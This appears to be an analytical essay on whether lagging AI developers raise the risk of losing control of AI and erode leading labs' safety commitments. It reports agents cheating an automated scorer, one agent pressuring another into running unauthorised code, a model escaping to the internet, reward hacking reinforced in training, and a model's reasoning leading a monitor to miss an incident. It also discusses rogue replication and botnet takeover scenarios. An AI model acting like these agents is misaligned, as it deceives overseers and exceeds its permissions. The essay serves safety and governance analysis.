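In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack did little damage only because the agents weren't capable enough. He thinks a more capable group of agents that strayed just as far from its developers' intentions could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within six to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

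Amodei wrote in September 2026, so his estimate puts this ability at the frontier between March and September 2027. If laggards stay four to seven months behind, as they have in cyber work, the best of them would reach it between July 2027 and April 2028. OpenAI also expects models from other developers, including open-source ones, to match the abilities behind its incident soon. Amodei and OpenAI could both be wrong about the timing, and a botnet of that size may be harder to build than Amodei thinks. But the order of events would be the same even if the dates were off by a year.

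When a laggard's model becomes capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the leaders' models will be some months ahead. As with misuse, that lead helps only if people use it to make a catastrophe harder to cause. They might fix the software that a runaway system would exploit, teach cloud companies to recognise one renting servers, or have stronger models monitor important networks. An agent that could have taken over the internet in March 2027 might then fail in October. If leaders keep their best models to themselves, or defenders are slow to adopt them, the laggard's system will face much the same defences as a leader's would have.

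A runaway system can also act before the laggard releases it, whereas an attacker has to wait for the release. Defenders may therefore get less warning from the frontier than the gap between release dates, especially when the laggard says little about what it is training.

### Whether controlled AI can hold off uncontrolled AI

One argument for optimism relies on an assumption that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Under this assumption, for any strategy an uncontrolled AI could use to gain lasting influence, people with AI on their side could use a similar one and do about as well with the same resources. If so, whoever starts with the most resources should keep the most influence. The leading developers have better models than a laggard, and far more computing power than a runaway copy of the laggard's model would have, so they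 should be able to outcompete it. Christiano also listed many ways the assumption could fail.

One problem with the argument that controlled AI can copy a rival's strategies is that it concerns a long contest for influence, while a catastrophe may take only one attack. Controlled AI can copy a rival's way of earning money or acquiring servers, but it can't protect a power grid by copying an attack on the grid. A defence has to work where and when the attack comes, and defences against a biological attack may take years to prepare.

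Uncontrolled systems may also act faster because they don't have to wait for a person's permission. During the Hugging Face attack, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on the company's systems. Another agent posted the word "GO" and a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead. By contrast, a company will usually want a person to agree before its AI system cuts off a customer's servers.

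METR described a slower threat in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), in which agents outside anyone's control earn money, for example by online fraud, buy computing power with it, run more copies of themselves and hide from the authorities. METR found no decisive barrier to such a population growing large. An open-weight model would make this easier, since the agents would not have to steal the weights and the developer could not switch them off. But defenders have a better chance against a slow threat. The agents need servers and payments, which other people can trace, and stronger models could help with the tracing. The leading developers' stronger models are therefore more useful against a population that grows over months than against a system that does its damage within days.

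The argument assumes that the strongest systems are the ones under control, but that wasn't true in July 2026. OpenAI's most persistent model was the attacker, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from a developer behind the frontier, to help contain it. This is encouraging because it shows that a defender needn't have the better model. However, the agents were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer and, as Greenblatt notes, only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Agents that tried to stay hidden might have lasted longer.

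Defenders outside a company also can't see what happens on its internal network. A laggard's system might spend weeks gaining access there before it touched anything a leader's model was guarding. Until then, the laggard's own monitoring is the only protection.

### What a laggard can learn from the leaders

Developers behind the frontier have the advantage that they can learn from mistakes others have already made. After the July attack, OpenAI published an account of what had gone wrong and what it was changing. It now trains models to recognise a broken task and stop, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. It requires reasoning to be monitored whenever models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol are given tools in training or testing. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is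 false.

Anthropic published the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could study it. It also found that more alignment training, which rewards a model for behaving as its developer intends, reduced the biased reasoning behind the incident. In a simulation of the same situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

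A lagging developer can adopt much of this without repeating the research. Removing impossible tasks from a test, checking that a supposedly isolated computer is isolated, and reading the logs all cost much less than training a model. A laggard that did these things could be safer at a given level of ability than the leader was when it first reached that level. This is the best argument that lagging developers add little risk of losing control, but it applies only to those that follow the norms.

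Even these developers would inherit incomplete safety methods. A 30 per cent rate of harmful action is still high, and Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. One of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the stakes as unreal. Companies also keep some details secret, as when OpenAI had parts of METR's report removed to protect its intellectual property. Training that corrects one company's model may work less well on another company's model if the behaviour developed differently.

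A developer that skips these steps may not notice that it has a problem. After the attack, OpenAI went back through the records and found that elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to its research model, and that the training had then reinforced the cheating. The leaders got their warning while the damage was still small. A careless developer behind them that never checks its records could miss its own warning and carry the same habit from one model to the next until it had a model capable of serious harm.

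Publishing the weights spreads the problem further. Everyone who runs the model as an agent gets its tendencies without the developer's monitors or isolated computers. The n in the formula then includes the people and companies running the model, as well as the developers that build one. Failures among those running the same model would share a cause, and a later version couldn't remove it from existing copies.

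## How a laggard's defection weakens leaders' restraint

A laggard that breaks safety norms could also make the leaders less careful. That might do more harm than the laggard's own model, because the leaders' models are more capable.

A laggard's defection could weaken leaders' restraint in three ways. Several leaders have written policies that let them weaken a safeguard when a rival's is weaker. A careful company may also lose customers, or its lead, to a rival that spends less on safety. Finally, the careful company's executives may decide that caution is futile because somebody else will build the same thing anyway.

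Even careful competitors put pressure on a leader, so only the extra pressure from a laggard's carelessness is an effect of its lapse.

### A model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a simple version of this problem in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill, x, and chooses a level of care, s, between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest x − s finishes first. Its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

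A team values winning safely at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. The number e, called enmity, measures how much the team minds losing. When e is 1, the team considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader takes care s, the follower can win by taking care just below s − Δ, and winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking therefore pays only if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which is the same as s being greater than Δ/e. The leader can be careful up to that point without tempting the follower to overtake, so

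leader's care = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

If losing is half as bad as a disaster, a leader that is 0.5 ahead can be completely careful. A leader that is only 0.1 ahead chooses a care level of 0.2 out of 1, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

In this version the follower adjusts its care to the leader's. But a defector might take no care whatever the leader does, in which case the leader stays ahead only if its own care is below Δ. If the follower kept to a norm of 0.6, the leader could take care up to 0.6 + Δ and stay ahead.

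| Leader's lead | Leader's care if the follower keeps to 0.6 | Leader's care if the follower takes none | Care lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 or more | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A careless follower that is close behind can therefore lead the leader to abandon most of its caution, even if the follower never wins or releases anything. A follower that is far enough behind has no such effect.

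In practice, leads and the delays caused by precautions are both measured in months. On this reasoning, a laggard four to seven months behind gives a leader no reason to drop precautions that delay it by less than that. The leader's nearest rival matters more, and it is usually another leader. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a November 2026 passage in which Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

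The model is heavily simplified. It assumes that the race has one finish line, that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that every precaution slows a team down. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger can grow with more teams, and when teams know more about their own and each other's skill. AI companies get a lot of that knowledge from public benchmarks.

### What leaders' policies allow

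Some leading developers describe in their safety frameworks how a rival's carelessness would affect their own restraint. Williams and colleagues reviewed 13 organisations' frameworks in October 2025 and found that at least six took competitors' models into account, explicitly or by implication.

OpenAI had no such clause in its first framework, from 2023, and added one in April 2025. The clause lets OpenAI weaken the safeguards it requires in a capability area if another frontier developer builds or releases a model with a "High" or "Critical" capability in that area and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support that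 claim.

The requirement that OpenAI keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, and it would work well against a rival with slightly weaker safeguards. It constrains OpenAI much less when the rival has none. Almost any filter is stronger than refusal training on an open-weight model, because users can remove that training.

OpenAI may soon replace this clause. It announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, says the company was still working on a document to codify its new practices.

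Google DeepMind first wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025 but kept the reasoning. The newer version describes some precautions as having much less social value unless the whole industry applies them. It also allows Google DeepMind to protect a model's weights less strictly if publicly available models have similar abilities and weaker security.

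Meta, Microsoft and Amazon take rivals into account less visibly, in how they define danger. Meta counts a model as reaching its "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not happen without "this particular model". Microsoft considers how much a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models, and Amazon has a similar test that may also cover other models. Under definitions like these, a rival's release can shift the baseline so that a company's next model may no longer qualify as dangerous, without the company deciding to lower its safeguards.

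### How Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic's policy has changed more than any of these. Its first version, from September 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and Anthropic's AI could help stop it. Even then, the company would do so only in consultation with governments.

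In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception. It might now lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent measures and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk. It promised to acknowledge the total risk and to press the American government to regulate.

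Until February 2026, safety was the default and a rival's behaviour was grounds for an exception. Anthropic reversed this in version 3.0 of its policy. It had previously committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other companies did, and to pausing training if it couldn't control what it was building. The new policy separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of its competitors from a more ambitious list that it recommends for the whole industry but no longer commits to following alone.

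Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) describes this as a collective action problem, in which each party's sensible choice leads to a bad result for all. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the best models and to influence policy. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

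In place of the old commitment, the policy has three that depend on competitors:

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a highly capable model | To delay its own development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and to delay until it can |
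| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" is a demanding standard. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly helped double the pace of AI progress.

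A single careless developer can release Anthropic from both promises to delay, because neither applies if even one competitor has such a model, or soon will, and can't show that it is safe. Anthropic partly filled this gap in April 2026 by adding that it might pause in other circumstances too, and in the July version it says it would "strongly consider" doing so. That is a statement of intent, and outsiders would find it hard to show that the company had broken it.

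Anthropic has also made the argument about competitors harder to use quietly. If a decision to proceed despite a high total risk relies heavily on that argument, the risk report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern Anthropic. In the report, Anthropic must compare its models and precautions with its rivals', explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the total risk.

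Anthropic and critics of such clauses both worry about a race to the bottom, but the critics expect the clauses to cause it. Williams and colleagues warned in 2025 that judging risk against competitors lets the least responsible company set the standard for everyone, and that one defector could set off a rapid decline in safeguards as others tried to keep up. Both fears can be justified. A company that holds to its standards alone may lose influence, and a company that drops them gives its rivals a reason to do the same. Which danger is greater depends on how much influence the careful company has, and Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own influence.

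### Which developers' lapses count

A laggard can rarely trigger these clauses in a way that affects a leader's best models. OpenAI's clause refers to frontier developers, but its threshold is a fixed level of capability, so a strong laggard's model might qualify once it reaches "High". By then OpenAI would normally have better models, and the laggard's release would be no reason to weaken their safeguards. The clause would mostly affect OpenAI's models that are about as capable as the laggard's.

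Google DeepMind's rule on protecting weights is the one that most clearly covers laggards that release open weights, because it refers to any publicly available model. But this rule, too, relaxes security only for a model whose abilities are already public.

Whether a laggard affects Anthropic's promises to delay depends on what "soon" means. A developer two years from a highly capable model has no bearing on them, but one four to seven months behind might. If Anthropic built such a model tomorrow and expected a careless laggard to match it in five months, it could argue that neither promise applied, or that five months was a significant lead and it should use the time. The policy gives no number, so Anthropic would have to make this judgement when commercial pressure was greatest.

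### How a company could check that a rival is careless

A clause that depends on a rival's safeguards being weak is only as reliable as the company's knowledge of those safeguards. Williams and colleagues divide the checking into three steps and find serious difficulties at each.

1. **Has the other model passed the capability threshold?** A company might overestimate a rival's model and relax for no reason. Companies struggle to answer this question even about their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections, it was still working out whether the model needed them. For a rival's model, it may have to rely on published scores that are incomplete, hard to compare or exaggerated.
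2. **Does the other model lack equivalent safeguards?** Here the danger is underestimating the rival. Companies keep some safeguards secret, testers can't see all of them from a model's behaviour, and different techniques may protect equally well. Companies also seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring how well their own safeguards work.
3. **Would weaker safeguards leave the total risk about the same?** The company has to decide how large an increase would matter, and which safeguards it could relax without exceeding it. It also has to assume that attackers can already get the same help from the rival's model, which may not be true.

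Bias makes this worse, because a company under pressure to release a product has a strong incentive to overrate its own safeguards and underrate its competitor's.

The first two steps are easier with open-weight laggards because anyone can download the model, measure what it can do and try to remove its refusals, as AISI and others have done. A leader that wanted to cite a careless rival could therefore find the best evidence against an open-weight laggard, even though a closed rival's lapses might matter more to it. But the third step is no easier, because an attacker may gain more from the two models together than from either alone.

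### Commercial pressure

Most of the evidence of commercial pressure comes from the people under it. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios in August that market pressures would partly determine how long the companies' restraint lasted. At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public.

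Safety measures use computing power and slow research. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI tightened the monitoring and isolation of its models in training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored, and describes the wider security work as bringing "great cost and delays to frontier research". A competitor that skips this work can use the same computing power and staff time to improve its models.

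None of this evidence singles out laggards. Customers who want the best model will compare OpenAI with Anthropic or Google, so those companies mostly risk losing customers to one another. Laggards compete more on price, and for customers whose legitimate work is blocked by a leader's filters. A security researcher whose requests keep being refused may move to an open-weight model that doesn't refuse them, and a leader that loses enough such customers could loosen its filters. This is plausible, but it is an inference, and a laggard with cheap models and good safeguards would take some of those customers too.

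Competition can also reward care. Williams and colleagues list advantages such as customers' trust, readiness for future regulation and protection from scandal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which Anthropic uses recruitment to encourage safety practices at other companies. When candidates join because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

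His account rests on his own experience, and the effect may be weaker on laggards that recruit from other countries or talent pools. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to set this example, which encourages other companies to race too. He doesn't think the example justifies the racing, because he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate.

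### The pauses of 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down more than once in 2026, so rivals' carelessness had not destroyed leaders' restraint by then.

OpenAI acted first, announcing on 7 August that it was slowing the release of Astra, a new model that it thought might have reached its "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. A week later Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

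This was close to a situation that Anthropic had said in July hadn't yet arisen, in which one leader pauses and another carries on. It didn't produce a race to the bottom. About two weeks later, Anthropic also paused some training after Claude models had taken unauthorised actions (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

In late September OpenAI announced another pause because an internal model had bypassed security and reached the internet. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from 23 October, describes how the company resumed frontier training with stronger defences.

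All of these pauses followed incidents or alarming test results, but Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted Anthropic's next delay. On 30 November he announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and the model's alignment. He might extend the delay if the company had not made enough progress by January, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. On the same day, the heads of OpenAI called for shared safety standards and for limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, adds that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts a company at a competitive disadvantage.

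Outsiders can't easily tell how much the companies gave up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the announcement were a cover for racing ahead, an insider would probably expose it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that the changes of pace were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of case-by-case decisions.

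Freedman suggested that OpenAI's August pause was also meant to keep more of its researchers from leaving. Several senior safety staff had already left. If he is right, leaders face pressure from their own employees that a laggard's behaviour does little to weaken and that partly offsets the pressure from competitors.

### How much time the pauses gain

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, used a computer model of how AI speeds up AI research to estimate the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

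The figure is small because Anthropic delayed one stage of training without stopping its other research. Its researchers can keep finding better methods and preparing better data during the six weeks, and the delayed run will probably benefit from both. Lifland does not show the calculation behind the two to three days, and the model depends on uncertain assumptions about how much AI will speed up research. But even if the true figure were five times as high, it would still be about two weeks.

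At the same time, Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. He suggests that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how waiting periods would affect a later milestone than the one Lifland examined.

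| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities (Lifland) | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | About 2 months |
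| 60-day wait | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 126 days |

Gould and Bostock explain that waiting periods gain little because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The estimates also depend on companies keeping to the policy throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has so far adopted the 14-day wait only as an experiment.

Some critics see these figures as evidence that the restraint is mostly symbolic. Häggström had earlier compared the companies to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and said Amodei's plan was like slowing to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

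The pauses therefore show that leaders will accept delays of a few weeks, even with careless competitors behind them, but not whether they would accept much longer ones if safety required it. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used it to improve alignment. He estimates that the American lead over Chinese developers is shorter than that. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years and therefore probably require an agreement with China.

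### Whether slowing the frontier slows laggards too

How long a leader can afford to wait depends partly on how much laggards rely on it. If they advance only by copying the leaders, a pause at the frontier eventually holds them up as well, and the leader loses nothing to them by waiting. If they do all their own research, every month of delay brings them a month closer. In general,

lead after the delay = lead before − (1 − q) × length of the delay

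where q is the share of the leader's delay that also holds back the laggard. For a leader that starts six months ahead, the results are as follows:

| Delay at the frontier | Laggard does its own research (q = 0) | Half the delay carries over (q = 0.5) | Laggard only copies (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 4.5 months ahead | 5.25 months ahead | 6 months ahead |
| 6 months | Level | 3 months ahead | 6 months ahead |
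| 12 months | 6 months behind | Level | 6 months ahead |

Laggards could rely on leaders through distillation, published research and the example of their products. Epoch AI found that the average lag stayed at three to four months while the frontier sped up. This could be because laggards rely on leaders, but it could also be because both groups adopted the same new training methods at about the same time, or because laggards are very capable themselves. Moonshot and Z.ai have skilled researchers who would keep working if Anthropic stopped. The value of q is probably well above 0 and well below 1, but nobody seems to have measured it.

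Even a laggard that copies leaders' models would not slow down as soon as the leaders paused training. Their existing models stay on sale during a pause, so the laggard can keep learning from them until it has matched them. The pause slows the laggard only when the leaders' next model arrives late.

Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic have made distillation much harder and that Chinese companies are starting to fall behind as a result. He thinks this may be one reason the leaders now feel able to slow down. He gives no figures, and in early December the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind in general ability. If he is right, the leaders have lengthened their lead but also made the remaining laggards more independent. An eight-month lead over a rival that does all its own research would allow a pause of at most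 eight months, while a four-month lead over one that relies on the leader for three-quarters of its progress would allow up to 16.

The pauses so far have been much shorter than any of these estimates of the lead. A six-week pause would use up between a fifth and just over a third of a four-to-seven-month lead, even if laggards didn't slow down at all.

### Whether laggards are a cause or an excuse

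The clearest documented case of laggards' lapses affecting a leader's decision is OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in 2025. The company justified the release partly by comparing gpt-oss with open-weight models that had been tested less carefully. But gpt-oss also did not reach OpenAI's "High" capability threshold, so the company might have released it anyway.

Anthropic's change of policy is a weaker example. The company gave other developers' behaviour as its reason, but it said that what it was preparing for had not happened, and it didn't blame any particular laggard. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic rolled back its commitment to pause in the February revision. Such a commitment becomes more expensive as a company gets closer to having to keep it, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to drop it whatever laggards did. Its stated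 reason may still have been sincere, and the delay it announced nine months later is some evidence that it still takes safety seriously when nothing obliges it to.

Arguments that restraint is futile mostly concern who builds powerful AI first, so a laggard's safety record makes little difference to them. Amodei rejects stopping AI development partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He would have the same objection if every Chinese developer published a risk assessment and guarded its models perfectly. President Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and meant to stay there. In the race model, a large lead lets a leader be careful, so Trump's argument supports keeping the lead but is a weak reason not to use some of it to be more careful.

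A laggard's safety lapses have probably weakened leaders' restraint only a little so far, mainly by making it easier for leaders to justify releasing models about as capable as the laggard's. A laggard's speed matters more than its carelessness, because its speed limits how long leaders can wait. Carelessness could matter much more if a laggard came within a few months of automating AI research, because it would then be close enough to affect leaders' decisions about their best models and to release Anthropic from its promises to delay.

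A leader that cites laggards in good faith can name the laggard's model, publish tests of what that model does without safeguards, and relax only the precautions that the model has made useless. OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's rules on risk reports both require something close to this. A company that refers only to "competitors" or "China" hasn't shown that another developer's lapse forced it to act.
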